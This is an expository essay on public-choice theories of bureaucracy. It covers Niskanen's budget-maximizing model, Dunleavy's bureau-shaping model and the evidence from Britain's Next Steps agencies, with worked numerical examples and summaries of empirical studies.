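Kress (1989), in *Niskanen effects in the California Community Colleges*, found that administrators tried to increase both their output and their discretionary budgets. The regressions did not show the chronic oversupply that Niskanen had predicted. When money was very tight, the colleges appeared to cut costs to keep some discretionary budget rather than spend everything on output. In Niskanen's 1971 model, a bureau in that position has no slack, so Kress's results fit his 1975 version better. The colleges may also have acted out of prudence, keeping some money in hand after losing income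 in case they lost more.

Hayes, Razzolini and Ross (1998), in *Bureaucratic choice and nonoptimal provision of public goods*, built a model of a slack-maximizing official and compared it with data on Illinois municipalities. They estimated each municipality's efficiency and looked for characteristics associated with waste. Slack was higher in communities that were richer, had less educated residents, or faced little competition for residents. Wyckoff's model predicts the same link between wealth and slack for a national department. But a rich town may also pay for better service, such as faster emergency response, which a researcher could mistake for slack if the output data omit it.

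Federal aid to state and local governments was cut during the 1980s, and federal grants fell from 28% of their spending in 1980 to 20% in 1990. Boisso, Grosskopf and Hayes (1996), in *The Response of Local Governments to Reagan-Bush Fiscal Federalism*, treated this as a fall in local governments' income, which in Wyckoff's model should reduce slack. They studied police and fire services in Illinois, with data on 33 to 44 municipalities in each year. Their measure of productivity combines how close each municipality comes to the best performers, which they call efficiency, with how much the best performers improve.

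Boisso and his colleagues report that efficiency rose by about 3% over the decade, while innovation declined. But their comparison leaves out the first year, when efficiency fell by more than 4%. Measured from 1980, efficiency fell 0.7% over the decade. A larger sample of police only did show a significant upward trend in efficiency. They had no yearly grant figures for each municipality, so they could not check whether the municipalities that lost the most aid improved the most.

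Even if they had found such a link, officials' preferences might not have caused it. Silkman and Young argued in 1982 that local voters have less reason to look for waste when outsiders pay for more of a service, and found evidence of this in library and school bus services. So a city that lost its grants might become more efficient because its residents had started looking for waste.

### Estimating the minimum cost

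Researchers usually estimate the minimum cost of a public service such as policing by comparing each agency with the best performers in the sample. Boisso and colleagues give the example of one producer that turns 2 units of input into 3 units of output and another that turns 5 into 5. At the first producer's rate, the second would produce 7.5 units, so its efficiency score is 5 divided by 7.5, or two-thirds.

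This method underestimates slack if even the best performer wastes money. Suppose three agencies could each do a job for 70, but they spend 90, 100 and 110. A researcher who takes the cheapest as the standard will estimate their slack at 0, 10 and 20, when it is really 20, 30 and 40. The ranking is right, but each estimate is 20 too low. This error is likely to be largest where no agency faces much pressure.

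The method can also find waste where there is none. Boisso and his colleagues could not measure safety directly, so they used population, the number of crimes, and the shares of residents who owned their homes or had a high school education. A town with good policing and a difficult location could still get a poor score. Estimates based on property values have a similar problem. Grossman and colleagues estimated a fixed effect for each city and counted the differences between them as inefficiency. Bridgeport ranked as the most efficient of the 49 cities, but it is within commuting distance of New York, and buyers will pay for that regardless of how well the city is run.

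Comparing physical inputs and outputs misses another possible source of waste, a poor mix of inputs. A police department may get the most from the officers and cars it has and still employ too many officers for the number of cars. Grosskopf and Hayes (1993) studied this choice in *Local Public Sector Bureaucrats and Their Input Choices*. Judging the mix requires knowing what each input costs as well as how much of it the agency uses.

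*Slack in public administration* argues that researchers need ways to measure changes in slack, because many public management reforms aim to reduce it. As with the power plants, a saving reveals slack only if the agency still does the same work.

Hugh-Jones (2011) argues in *How to Waste a Crisis* that budget cuts are a poor way to find slack, because an ineffective department can respond by reducing its output, which makes it look like an effective one with nothing to spare. Budget increases are more informative, because an effective department can do more with the extra money. Data on US libraries supported this argument, as the less productive libraries reduced their output by more than expected.

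### What Niskanen kept

By the 1990s Niskanen considered his original theory incomplete and, in an important sense, wrong. He gave up the assumption that officials maximize their budgets, partly because of Johnson and Libecap's early findings on pay. He also stopped assuming that the sponsor is passive and that the bureau and sponsor bargain over every possible combination of budget and output.

He still thought officials were much like executives elsewhere and behaved differently because of the conditions they worked in, such as the sponsor's poor knowledge of costs and the ban on keeping the surplus for themselves.

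In the revised theory, a bureau shares its discretionary budget with the politicians who oversee it. They take their share as, for example, jobs and contracts in the places they care about, and threaten closer monitoring if they do not get enough. Niskanen now expected budgets to be too large and the work to cost too much, but thought output might be too low. This makes the theory harder to test than the original, since neither high nor low output would contradict it. A researcher would also have trouble finding the politicians' share, because an overpriced contract in a favored district looks like an ordinary cost of the work.

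Some officials do not fit this pattern. Niskanen used Anthony Downs's term "zealots" for officials so devoted to their bureau's output that they will cut waste to produce more of it. According to The Monkey Cage, he said in 1991 that he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in government. He thought zealots usually lose, because too many of their colleagues and political overseers benefit from spending the money in other ways.

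## Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model, 1985–1991

Patrick Dunleavy thought Niskanen had misjudged who gains when an agency grows. According to Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, Dunleavy set out to demolish the public choice theories of bureaucracy and ended up producing one himself. He first set out his argument in full in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985) and developed it in his 1991 book, *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*. He kept the assumption that officials look after their own interests, but denied that one person at the top decides an agency's goals and that every agency is a hierarchy producing services with its own staff.

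### Why officials might not push for more money

In 1980 the top three ranks of the British civil service contained over 800 people in 47 departments, or about 17 in each. A department that wants a larger budget needs many of these officials to draft bids and defend them to the finance ministry. If a bid succeeds, all the officials benefit, including those who did nothing to help. Economists call such a benefit a collective good, and people tend to put too little effort into getting one.

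Dunleavy took his rule for when an official will make the effort from Anthony Downs's work on voting and Mancur Olson's on interest groups. Let *U* be what the official would gain from a larger budget, *p* the amount by which his own effort raises the chance of getting it, and *C* the cost of that effort to him. He will help only if

*pU* > *C*.

Suppose each of 20 officials would value a larger budget as much as 100 hours of free time. Each official who joins the campaign for it gives up 10 hours and raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. Joining is worth only 2 hours to him, so he stays out, although it would be worth 40 hours to the group.

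An official's rank affects all three terms. Junior staff may gain a lot from growth, because it creates posts they can move into and makes their jobs safer, but they have almost no influence over the budget. Senior officials have that influence and do most of the arguing for a larger budget, but they gain less because they already hold good posts. Many of the other benefits go to people outside the agency, such as those who use its services.

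Dunleavy also subtracts from *U* any disadvantages that growth brings officials, separately from the burden of campaigning for it. His example is postwar British public housing. A larger budget gave housing agencies more favors to hand out to construction companies, but the pressure to build more homes also made the agencies more dependent on those companies.

Senior officials will still ask for some budget growth. Suppose the head of an agency would work up to 12 hours to win the first extra million, and up to 10, 8 and 6 hours for the next three, because he fills the most useful posts first. The first million takes 2 hours to win and the next three take 4, 6 and 8, because the finance ministry resists larger requests more strongly. He will ask for only three million, even if the legislature would have granted ten, because the fourth takes more work than it is worth to him. In Niskanen's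 theory, the official keeps asking for more until the sponsor will grant no more or the budget would no longer cover the cost of the work he has promised.

This argument is weaker where one person dominates an agency. If he can win the budget almost alone and takes most of the credit, his position is much like that of Niskanen's bureaucrat.

### Four kinds of budget

An official's gain also depends on what the extra money pays for. *Shaping the Bureau or Maximising the Budget?* (Alter-Shaw, 2001), a doctoral thesis on New Zealand's public service, sets out the four budgets that Dunleavy distinguished. A hypothetical ministry spends 100 on its own operations, pays 900 to benefit recipients and private contractors, and gives 500 in grants to local councils. The councils also raise 300 in local taxes, which they spend under the ministry's planning rules.

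| Budget | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The ministry's own running costs, such as salaries, rent, computers and training | 100 |
| Bureau | The core budget plus payments to individuals, firms and other private recipients | 1,000 |
| Program | The bureau budget plus money passed to other public bodies | 1,500 |
| Super-program | The program budget plus other bodies' own spending over which the ministry has control | 1,800 |

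Junior and middle-ranking staff gain most from the core budget, since it pays for new posts and promotions. Senior officials gain more from the rest of the bureau budget, because awarding larger contracts gives them status and patronage and makes outside groups more eager to be on good terms with them. Increases in the program budget do less for anyone inside the ministry. Dollery and Hamburger add that the public and government scrutinize the program budget most, so an increase is hard to win and brings more work without much more pay.

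If the legislature adds 150 to the grants for councils, the ministry's program budget rises by 10%, but its core budget stays at 100 and nobody there gets a new post. Dunleavy could use this difference between the budgets to explain why Hood, Huby and Dunsire had found only a weak connection between a department's spending and its officials' welfare. He also pointed out that Niskanen used the word "budget" inconsistently. Niskanen mostly meant the bureau budget when he explained why officials want growth, but usually meant the program budget when he explained how their efforts enlarge the state.

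The core budget differs from the discretionary budget. Dollery and Hamburger place the discretionary budget inside the core, which is reasonable if officials take their surplus as extra staff or better offices. But the ministry's core budget of 100 might be the least it could run on, while it overpays its contractors by 50. The slack would then be in the part of the bureau budget outside the core. Dunleavy's categories group spending by who receives it, so they can't be used to measure how much of it is slack.

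### Eight types of agency

Dunleavy sorted agencies into five main types and three additional types by what they do and how their budgets are divided. The first five types in the table spend most of their program budgets on their own operations.

| Type | What it does | Core share of program budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Provides services with its own staff | Large | New Zealand's child protection service |
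| Regulatory | Limits what people, firms or other agencies may do | Large | Britain's Vehicle Inspectorate |
| Taxing | Collects revenue | Large | Britain's Board of Inland Revenue |
| Trading | Sells goods or services | Usually large, but smaller if materials are expensive | Britain's Royal Mint |
| Servicing | Supplies other public bodies without charging them | Usually large | Australian agencies that supplied other bureaus with offices and legal advice in 1982–83 |
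| Transfer | Pays benefits or subsidies | Very small | New Zealand's Income Support Service |
| Contracts | Pays private organizations to do the work | Small | New Zealand's Community Funding Agency |
| Control | Funds and supervises other public bodies | Small | Britain's Department of the Environment in the 1980s, which funded local councils |

Delivery agencies have the largest staffs, about twice as large as those of other types in Dunleavy's British data. A regulatory agency can have wide effects with a small budget because other people pay most of the cost. If a vehicle inspector finds bad brakes on a truck, the truck's owner pays for the repair. Taxing agencies resemble regulators, but they also bring in money, so Niskanen's comparison of value and cost is hard to apply to them. Servicing agencies turn into trading agencies if they start charging for their services, as many of the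 Australian ones had by 1991–92.

Dunleavy expected budget maximization, where it occurred at all, mainly in the five agency types with large core shares. More money for a child protection service mostly pays for its own staff and premises, so more of its officials have reason to want it, whereas a benefits office passes nearly all of any extra money on. Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, still argued that differences between agencies lead officials to behave differently. Some top officials may oversupply a service, as in defense, while others may let queues form or cut budgets too far, as in welfare.

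Dollery and Hamburger suggest a reason to expect the opposite pattern. Officials may find it easier to take money for themselves where the core budget is a small part of the total, because the sponsor is less likely to notice. If the hypothetical ministry adds 10 to its core budget, the core grows by 10% but the program budget by only 0.7%. In a delivery agency that spends its whole budget of 100 on itself, the same increase would be obvious because it would raise the total by 10%.

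An agency's type also depends on where the researcher draws its boundary. Suppose 70 of the ministry's core budget pays for handling benefits and contracts, 10 for administering grants and 20 for advising ministers. The ministry could count as one agency with a core share of 6.7%, or as three agencies with core shares of 7% for the payments office, 2% for the grants office and 100% for the policy unit. In 1989 Dunleavy proposed criteria for deciding which bodies belonged to the British central state. *The Quest for a Taxonomy of Government Organisations* describes two criteria, whether a minister directly controls the body and whether civil servants staff it. For Dunleavy's purposes, direct ministerial control alone was enough. Dollery and Hamburger note that a later study by Dunleavy and others split up some Australian organizations that were run as single bureaus, which made them easier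 to classify.

### What senior officials value

Dunleavy accepted that everyone wants a certain level of income and puts it before anything else. Once officials reach that level, they care less about further raises and more about the quality of their work.

The working conditions that senior officials prefer, according to Dunleavy, resemble those of a small advisory office in a capital city. They prefer innovative work that develops over time to repetitive tasks. They want long deadlines, freedom to manage as they see fit, and little public attention. They like small groups of able colleagues who get on well, with few layers of hierarchy. They also like to be near political power and to deal with important people. A large regional benefits office offers almost none of this. It has many junior staff, strict rules, quarrels over working conditions, and members of the public complaining about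 late payments.

Some of these preferences may also be common among lower-ranking staff. In 1966–67, at the peak of Britain's public housing boom, architects employed by local councils designed only half of the new public homes. By 1973 the program was half the size, but they designed 75% of it, so the number of homes they designed had fallen by only about a quarter. In Birmingham, council architects had spent the late 1960s drafting contracts, supervising builders and landscaping. By the mid-1970s they were again designing most of their department's housing. Dunleavy inferred that staff can be better off after a modest cut if they take back interesting work from outsiders. The architects did not have to arrange this themselves. Councils had not hired enough of them to keep up with the boom, so their share of the work rose when building slowed. The case therefore supports Dunleavy's point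 about what staff like better than it supports his claim that they reorganize agencies to get it.

### Five ways to reshape an agency

A senior official who dislikes his work can look for a better post elsewhere. Dunleavy expected most officials to try this first, because it is much easier than changing an agency. When better posts run out, senior officials can work together to change their agency, and Dunleavy described five ways to do so.

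The first is to reorganize internally. The ministry could put everyone who handles benefits and contracts into a separate division with its own manager. The top officials would then hear less about late payments and could spend more money and time on policy and research. The division would remain part of the ministry but would be easier to move out later.

Second, officials can change how the agency works, for example by replacing routine checks with more sophisticated systems for managing programs and analyzing policy. Such systems make the agency more influential and attract skilled staff. Dunleavy cites American figures that fit this. Between 1959 and 1978, the share of federal General Schedule employees in the bottom four of 18 grades fell from 40% to 21%, while the share in the top five rose from 6.5% to 14%. Total federal employment grew only from 2.24 million to 2.48 million. But supervisors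 could also have produced this pattern by putting people in higher grades than their work justified, as Johnson and Libecap found they did. Computers may also have replaced some clerks.

A third strategy is to redefine relations with outside partners. An agency that depends on contractors, councils and client groups has to spend time on them and may be blamed when they fail. Its officials can define each party's responsibilities in contracts or reduce the number of partners they depend on.

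Fourth, officials can compete with other bureaus for attractive work. The ministry might try to win responsibility for a new national strategy that needs a few well-paid analysts and regular meetings with ministers. Niskanen's officials also compete for new programs, but they care about how much money the programs bring, while a bureau-shaper may want the strategy even if it brings hardly any.

The last strategy, which Dunleavy considered by far the most radical, is to get rid of unwanted work by hiving it off or contracting it out to a private supplier. Britain's Next Steps agencies, created from 1988 onward to run government services, later became the best-known test of this idea.

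Bureau-shaping could face the same collective action problem that Dunleavy found in budget maximization. If all the senior officials will benefit from a reorganization, each has some reason to leave the work to the others. But reshaping an agency requires fewer people to cooperate than a broad campaign for a larger budget does, and the gains go mainly to the officials with enough influence to carry out the change. Junior staff whose work moves elsewhere may lose their chances of promotion and oppose the reorganization, but they have less influence over it.

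### A ministry sheds its delivery work

If the hypothetical ministry moves benefits and contracts into a new public agency, the agency takes over the 900 in payments and the 70 of core budget that pays for the staff who handle them. The effect on the ministry's budgets depends on how the agency gets its money and whether the ministry keeps its grants to councils.

| Stage | Core | Bureau | Program | Core share of program budget |
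|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 6.7% |
| Delivery moves to a new agency, which the ministry funds | 30 | 30 | 1,500 | 2% |
| The legislature funds the new agency directly | 30 | 30 | 530 | 5.7% |
| The grants to councils move to another ministry | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

In the second row, the ministry still has a program budget of 1,500, but it now passes 970 to the new agency and 500 to councils, which makes it a control agency. Its senior officials no longer run a large payments operation, though they still decide who gets the money. In the last row, the ministry has lost all its grants and contracts, along with the 10 of core budget that paid for administering grants, leaving only a small policy unit.

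*Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, Shaw's later article from the same New Zealand research, describes the end point of bureau-shaping as a small total budget made up mostly of the core budget, which fits the last row. But Dunleavy also expected delivery agencies to turn into control, transfer or contracts agencies, which have small core shares. Marsh and colleagues quote him as saying that the work British policy officials wanted to keep included "moving money around" as well as advising ministers. Officials with that preference might be happiest in the second row. A researcher looking only at the core share could therefore see it fall to 2% or rise to 100% after equally successful bureau-shaping.

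Dunleavy's list of agency types also has no type for the policy unit in the last row, although that unit is close to what he thinks officials want. Alter-Shaw proposes adding a policy type. A policy unit's core share is as high as a delivery agency's, so a researcher also needs to look at the size of the budget and the kind of work to tell the two apart.

According to Alter-Shaw, Oliver James, who studied the British reforms, thought a larger core budget brought senior officials some benefits but left them less time for policy, because they had to spend more time on personnel and other overheads. Alter-Shaw replies that this depends on which staff the money pays for. In the example, most of the original 100 paid for clerks and their managers, whereas the remaining 20 pays for policy analysts. A bureau-shaper might gladly give up the other 80 and then fight to increase the 20.

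Total spending is still 1,500 at every stage, and it would rise if the new agency needed its own lawyers and accountants.

### Did Dunleavy show that officials want this?

The political scientist Vivien Lowndes objected that Dunleavy had listed officials' preferences without showing that officials held them. Marsh and colleagues quote her complaint that he called these values commonly cited in administrative sociology but gave no references. Without separate evidence of what officials prefer, a researcher who sees a department shrink can easily infer that its officials wanted it to shrink.

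Surveys give Dunleavy some support. Norman and McMillan (1997), whose work Alter-Shaw reports, found that senior officials in New Zealand ranked variety and challenge above material rewards. In a 1999 survey of the country's public service chief executives, Goodman found that they valued leadership, autonomy, influence over policy and a sense of contributing to the country. Neither result shows that officials would rather work in a small policy unit. An official who wants to lead might prefer to run an organization with thousands of employees, and one who wants to serve the public might enjoy dealing with it directly.

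Marsh and colleagues also question the division between policy work and management. The head of a British department must choose who works on an issue, keep the work on schedule and make sure ministers hear about problems in time. This is management, but a bureau-shaper might enjoy it. The theory can allow for that by distinguishing managing a policy team from managing a payments office. A researcher then has to find out what officials actually do, since a job title containing "policy" or "management" would reveal little.

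### Could the theory fit any result?

Dunleavy can explain either the growth or the shrinking of a delivery agency, by saying that its large core budget gave officials reason to enlarge it or that they shrank it because they wanted better work. His 2019 account covers both an oversupply of defense and a shortage of welfare services. Other motives can lead to the same reorganizations. Shaw points out that senior officials might move a service elsewhere to improve it, or because their own department lacks the necessary skills.

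Officials who accept cuts may simply be doing what ministers want. Andrew Dunsire studied British departments in the decade to 1985, when most of them cut both spending and staff. He found no conclusive evidence that senior officials gained higher pay or more promotions by cooperating, and thought the traditional idea of a civil servant who serves the public explained their behavior best. But this evidence is also compatible with Dunleavy's theory, in which officials do not need a pay rise to accept cuts.

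The best reply is that Dunleavy tied his predictions to an agency's type and an official's rank, which researchers can establish in advance. If budget maximization is more common in agencies with a large core share, those agencies should grow faster. Small policy and control agencies should also become more common over time, while delivery work moves to separate bodies.

Dollery and Hamburger checked these predictions against Australian federal bureaus between 1982–83 and 1991–92. They found no relation between a bureau's core share and the growth of its staff. This counts against both Dunleavy's prediction and their own suggestion that officials would expand more easily where the core share was small. The number of contracts and control agencies stayed at 13, and delivery agencies fell only from 72 to 70. Regulatory and taxing agencies increased from 15 to 27, and their staff grew by about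 half. Of the 67 bureaus created during the period, only 15 clearly came from splitting policy work from delivery.

Dollery and Hamburger did find support for Dunleavy's expectation that officials might not effectively resist making their agencies more commercial. But the agencies that lost staff were mainly defense bureaus and those that supplied services to the rest of government. Dunleavy could revise his account of which work officials dislike, but Dollery and Hamburger thought that little of the model would be left if he also had to revise his account of where the resources went. The theory can therefore fail a test, at least while its predictions stay fixed. This test is limited, though, because staff numbers do not show how senior officials spent their time, and a department can move routine work into a separate division without creating a new bureau.

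### How much power do officials have?

Dollery and Hamburger thought that both Niskanen and Dunleavy had overstated officials' power to change their agencies. Labor governments held office in Australia throughout the period they studied. A centre-left government under pressure to limit spending would be expected to put more staff into regulation, taxes and benefits, and fewer into defense and internal services. The politicians' preferences explain the pattern without any assumption about what work senior officials liked.

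British evidence raises a similar doubt. Alter-Shaw cites a report by the political scientist Peter Self that the staff cuts of the 1970s and early 1980s removed almost twice as many top posts as middle-ranking ones. Officials who controlled the cuts would hardly have chosen this pattern unless those who stayed expected to gain a great deal from having fewer rivals.

Part of Dunleavy's argument doesn't require officials to have as much power as this objection supposes. He wrote that senior officials accept or promote reforms that most people believe politicians imposed on them. If ministers demand a smaller civil service, for example, senior officials may suggest moving out the work they like least. That would still be bureau-shaping, even if the officials could never have started the reform. James (2001), in *The 'Next Steps' agency model in UK central government 1988-1998*, found the original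 model inadequate and revised it along these lines. In his version, officials respond to pressure from politicians by passing executive work to agencies, using a design offered by ambitious colleagues in a central unit.

This makes the theory more plausible but the officials' influence harder to detect. If ministers and senior officials both favor a reorganization, researchers cannot tell from the outcome whose preference mattered. They learn more from cases where the two disagree, or from records of who proposed the change and what alternatives they rejected.

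## Britain's Next Steps agencies and the dispute over them, 1988–2004

On 18 February 1988 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Parliament that agencies inside government departments would, as far as practicable, run services and leave policy advice to the departments. The program became known as Next Steps, after the report that proposed it. Ten years later most civil servants worked in these agencies or in bodies run on similar lines, while most senior officials had stayed in the departments that advised ministers. Dunleavy had expected senior officials to want a division much like this one. Political scientists were still arguing in 2004 about whether those officials had caused it.

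### A 90-day report

Four days after winning the 1979 election, Thatcher set up a small Efficiency Unit to look for waste. Cooper, Tweedie and colleagues read her declassified files for *From "business-like" to businesses* (2021) and found that ministers grew reluctant to let the unit into their departments, and that the departments saved much less than the unit had said they could. In November 1986 Thatcher's adviser on efficiency, Robin Ibbs, had three members of the unit spend 90 days reviewing the progress of management reform. One official told them that the "golden route to the top" was through policy, not management.

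The Next Steps report recommended that departments set the policy and the budget, and that agencies do the rest. James (2003) describes the arrangement in *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall*. Each agency had its own budget and a chief executive recruited by open competition. The department was supposed to stay out of the agency's daily business and exempt it from some of the usual rules. In return, the chief executive had to meet performance targets, and part of their pay, or in extreme cases their job, depended on the results. Most agencies were funded by a grant from the parent department, which makes them close to Niskanen's bureaus, with the department as sponsor. Others, called trading agencies, charged their customers.

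An agency had limited independence. Its staff were still civil servants, and it had no legal existence apart from its department. A framework document set out the division of work between agency and department, and a minister could rewrite it without going to Parliament.

The Efficiency Unit planned to move 95% of Britain's 600,000 civil servants into agencies within five years. The first three agencies, which inspected vehicles, registered companies and printed government documents, had only about 6,000 staff between them, according to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back*. Growth after that was fast, according to figures in Hogwood, Judge and McVicar's *Agencies, ministers and civil servants in Britain* (2001).

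| April | Agencies | Staff in agencies | Share of civil servants in agencies or bodies run on similar lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 3 | 5,800 | 1% |
| 1991 | 48 | 177,000 | 37% |
| 1993 | 82 | 249,000 | 60% |
| 1995 | 97 | 277,000 | 68% |
| 1998 | 112 | 277,000 | 77% |

The last column includes bodies such as the Inland Revenue, which reorganized along agency lines without becoming an agency. The share in that column rose after 1995 because the civil service shrank, while the agencies employed no more people in 1998 than in 1995. James counted differently in his 2001 thesis and found 138 agencies with 65% of civil servants in 1998.

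He also found that much of the work had already been partly separate. In 69% of cases the reform completed a division that existed before 1988, and in another 14% it largely changed the label. Only 14% of the agencies, including the huge Benefits Agency, were carved out of work that had been an integral part of a department. Hogwood and colleagues add that the departments left behind varied widely. The Department of Social Security had 84,000 of its 87,000 staff in agencies, while the Department of Culture, Media and Sport had a single agency with 231 people, because it worked mainly through 37 other public bodies.

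### Why it looked like a prediction come true

Dunleavy published his theory in 1985, before the Efficiency Unit had proposed anything like the Next Steps agencies. After the reform, the Department of Social Security came close to his description of what senior officials want. A few thousand people stayed at headquarters to work on policy, while agencies ran the local offices and dealt with their queues and late payments. Marsh and colleagues point out that even Dunleavy's 1991 book did not mention Next Steps by name. He did write there that most senior civil servants had endorsed the government's strategy of separating policy from delivery, citing a newspaper article.

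The history before 1988 fits the bureau-shaping model less well. In 1968 a committee under Lord Fulton recommended moving routine work out of departments to independent boards. Ministers created a few such bodies in the early 1970s, but the idea went little further, partly because senior officials resisted it. If they disliked routine work as much as the model assumes, they should have supported the change.

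James answers this by assuming that senior officials want both time for policy work, as Dunleavy said, and a large budget for the routine work beneath them, as Niskanen said. They would therefore most like a big department that they do not have to manage, and for a long time ministers let them have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they could choose among three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Senior officials' time spent on policy | Routine budget inside the department | Would ministers accept it? |
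|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the routine work and neglect it | 70% | 900 | Until the 1980s |
| Keep the routine work and manage it closely | 30% | 900 | Yes |
| Move the routine work to an agency | 65% | 0 | Yes |

An official who cared only about policy work might also have wanted to keep the first arrangement, but would have had little reason to fight Fulton's proposal. James's official would have fought it, because he would have lost the budget and gained no time. In the 1980s ministers began to insist that somebody manage the services properly, which ruled out the first arrangement. James's official then had to choose between the other two and preferred the agency.

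James calls this indirect bureau-shaping, because the design came from the Efficiency Unit and not from the departments' own officials.

### The case from Social Security and the whole program

James studied Social Security most closely. In July 1988 its minister, John Moore, told Parliament that he had asked his officials whether an agency could run the benefits system, which employed nearly 90,000 people, or nearly 90% of the department's staff (Hansard, 1988). By May 1989 their study had concluded that agencies could run virtually all the department's operational tasks better (Hansard, 1989). Officials who were likely to stay at headquarters therefore helped decide how much work would leave it, though they did so at their minister's request.

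Across the program as a whole, James found that in the average department with agencies, 70% of senior officials worked in the parent department after the split, although most of the staff did not. He counts this as support for bureau-shaping in his concluding chapter, *The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies*. But senior officials had always been concentrated at headquarters, since a benefits office needs one manager and many clerks. James would have found much the same figure if the reformers had separated each headquarters from the rest of its department without moving anyone. Showing that these officials spent more of their time on policy after the split would be better evidence.

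James also compared bureau-shaping with the government's own account, which he calls the public interest perspective. In that account, politicians wanted better services, chose agencies as the means and had neutral officials carry out the plan. It implied that 95% of civil servants would end up in agencies, whereas bureau-shaping implied between half and three-quarters. The actual share in 2001 was 57%. This favors James's argument only slightly, because a government can miss its target for many reasons unrelated to officials' preferences, and because the share had already passed three-quarters by 1998 if bodies run on agency lines are included.

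His better argument is that when politicians began to demand better management, they had no detailed plan for agencies, so officials had room to influence what happened. He thinks the officials acted partly out of self-interest, but also believed that a separate headquarters was the best place to make policy.

Cline (2004), reviewing James's *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall*, doubted that the Social Security case could support conclusions about the whole program. He also noted that James had interviewed senior officials but no politicians, and that the prime minister could have imposed agencies even if every senior official had objected. Cline thought James should have discussed the possibility that politicians wanted agencies for selfish reasons.

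### What happened to the budgets

In his theory, James also expected that once the agencies existed, the people running them would push up their budgets, as Niskanen's officials do, while the government expected savings.

Between 1995–96 and 1997–98, real administrative costs fell by 5.3% in the grant-funded agencies and rose by 8.2% in the trading agencies. This is nearly the reverse of what Niskanen's reasoning implies, since the grant-funded agencies are the ones that resemble his bureaus. The trading agencies may have spent more because they had more customers to serve. James accepts that the government's account fits the grant-funded agencies better, while his own fits the trading agencies better.

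Over a longer period he found increases. By 2001 the Benefits Agency's administrative costs were 9% higher in real terms than when it opened in 1991, but its program costs had risen by 13%, so administration had become about 3.5% cheaper for each pound of program spending. The difference was larger across central government, where administrative spending rose by 17% between 1988 and 2001 and total spending rose by 32%, so administration's share fell. These totals show that agencies did not make government cheaper, but they are weak evidence that anyone was trying to make it more expensive, because the amount of work changed too.

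They also do little to explain why the agencies exist. A chief executive may have padded his budget in 1997 whether ministers had forced the agency on a reluctant department in 1990 or the department had been glad to set it up.

James's findings on quality show more about what a sponsor loses when it moves routine work away. The Benefits Agency processed claims faster, which its targets rewarded. Fraud and error, which had less weight in the early targets, still accounted for about 7% of social security spending in the mid-1990s, and around a quarter of the people entitled to the main benefits did not receive them. Poor exchange of information between the agency and headquarters also harmed the policy work that the split was supposed to protect.

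James thinks reformers who wanted only the best way to run services would have foreseen such trouble, since governments had already faced it in the nationalized industries. But haste could explain the oversight just as well. The Efficiency Unit proposed to reorganize nearly the whole civil service after a 90-day review, and Cooper and colleagues found that nobody ran a trial first.

### What 77 officials said

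Between 1996 and 1998, Marsh and colleagues interviewed 77 senior civil servants, 51 of them retired, about changes in the Home Office, Trade and Industry, Social Security and the former Department of Energy. About two-thirds had served both before and after 1988. The group included far more people from the top ranks than a random sample would have, but Dunleavy thought top officials were best placed to reshape a department.

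If he was right, senior officials should have preferred policy advice to management, encouraged the creation of agencies, and had less managing to do afterward.

The officials differed on the first point. Some preferred policy work, some preferred management and some wanted a mixture. One permanent secretary, the top official in a department, had spent about half his time on policy before Next Steps and less than 30% after it. He said that the department ran more efficiently and that he welcomed the change. People can come to accept a job they can't alter, so his satisfaction afterward is an uncertain guide to what he would have chosen. But the interviews by Marsh and colleagues do show that officials did not all share one preference, which is all their argument required.

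The second proposition had weaker support. None of the officials thought the initiative had come from the civil service. They credited Thatcher and Peter Kemp, who managed the program from the Cabinet Office with her support. Kemp recalled that Whitehall, the central departments in London, received the report "with what I can only describe as a dull thud". Trade and Industry moved early because its minister, David Young, was keen on agencies. Officials in Social Security considered whether to make a token gesture or do something big, and one recalled that "expediency suggested the latter option".

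Officials who disliked the idea of agencies did little to stop it. Many told Marsh and colleagues that an elected government was entitled to have its way, and that a sense of public service guided their actions. An official who accepts an agency out of duty looks the same from outside as one who is glad to lose the work, so this explanation is as hard to test as Dunleavy's.

However, Kemp was a civil servant, and so were the members of the Efficiency Unit who had written the report. When the interviewees said that politicians had driven the reform, they meant that the departments had not. This fits James's account, in which officials at the center invent the agency and officials in the departments adopt it under pressure.

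The answers on the third proposition were the most damaging to Dunleavy's argument. More than 80% of the officials thought permanent secretaries did more managing than before the reform, and none thought their policy role had grown. A permanent secretary now had to keep several agencies working together and spend more time answering to Parliament for the department's money. Ministers also relied less on their most senior advisers for ideas. Several interviewees said Thatcher wanted people who would carry out decisions she had already made.

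A second reform reduced the number of senior posts. From 1994 to 1996 every department had to review its senior management, and most removed a layer. Trade and Industry reduced its senior officials by 59, or 27%, in the two years to January 1996. Social Security reduced its number from 64 to 57. Like the earlier loss of top posts that Peter Self reported, these cuts suggest that by then senior officials did not control the shape of their departments. They are weaker evidence about 1988, when the agencies began.

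The interviews also show that Grade 5 officials, several ranks below the permanent secretary, gained a larger policy role. They began to brief ministers directly instead of sending their advice up through their superiors. This matters for the comparison with James, who counted everyone from Grade 1 to Grade 5 as a senior official, whereas Marsh and colleagues asked mainly about the top of that group. Permanent secretaries could lose policy work while Grade 5s gain it. The theory would then fit less powerful officials better but fit the most powerful poorly, and Dunleavy needed it to work for the powerful.

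### The Home Office and its prisons

The most useful case is prisons, over which senior officials and ministers disagreed. Prisons employed nearly 80% of the Home Office's staff, and running them meant dealing with buildings, guards, strikes and escapes. If the bureau-shaping theory is right, senior officials should have been glad to see prisons leave the department.

Several people told Marsh and colleagues that Home Office officials had opposed making the Prison Service an agency. The officials regarded prisons as central to the department and expected to spend part of their careers working on them. They worried that they would no longer know best what should happen in a prison. Douglas Hurd, home secretary until 1989, was not interested in the idea either. After a serious riot at Strangeways prison in Manchester, a later home secretary, Kenneth Baker, saw an agency as a way to distance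 himself somewhat from the prisons, and the Prison Service became an agency.

Dunleavy could reasonably reply that running prisons is not routine work, because it is politically sensitive and offers interesting posts to ambitious people. But a researcher would have to decide which work counts as routine before finding out what officials wanted to keep, or the theory could not be shown to be wrong about any particular service.

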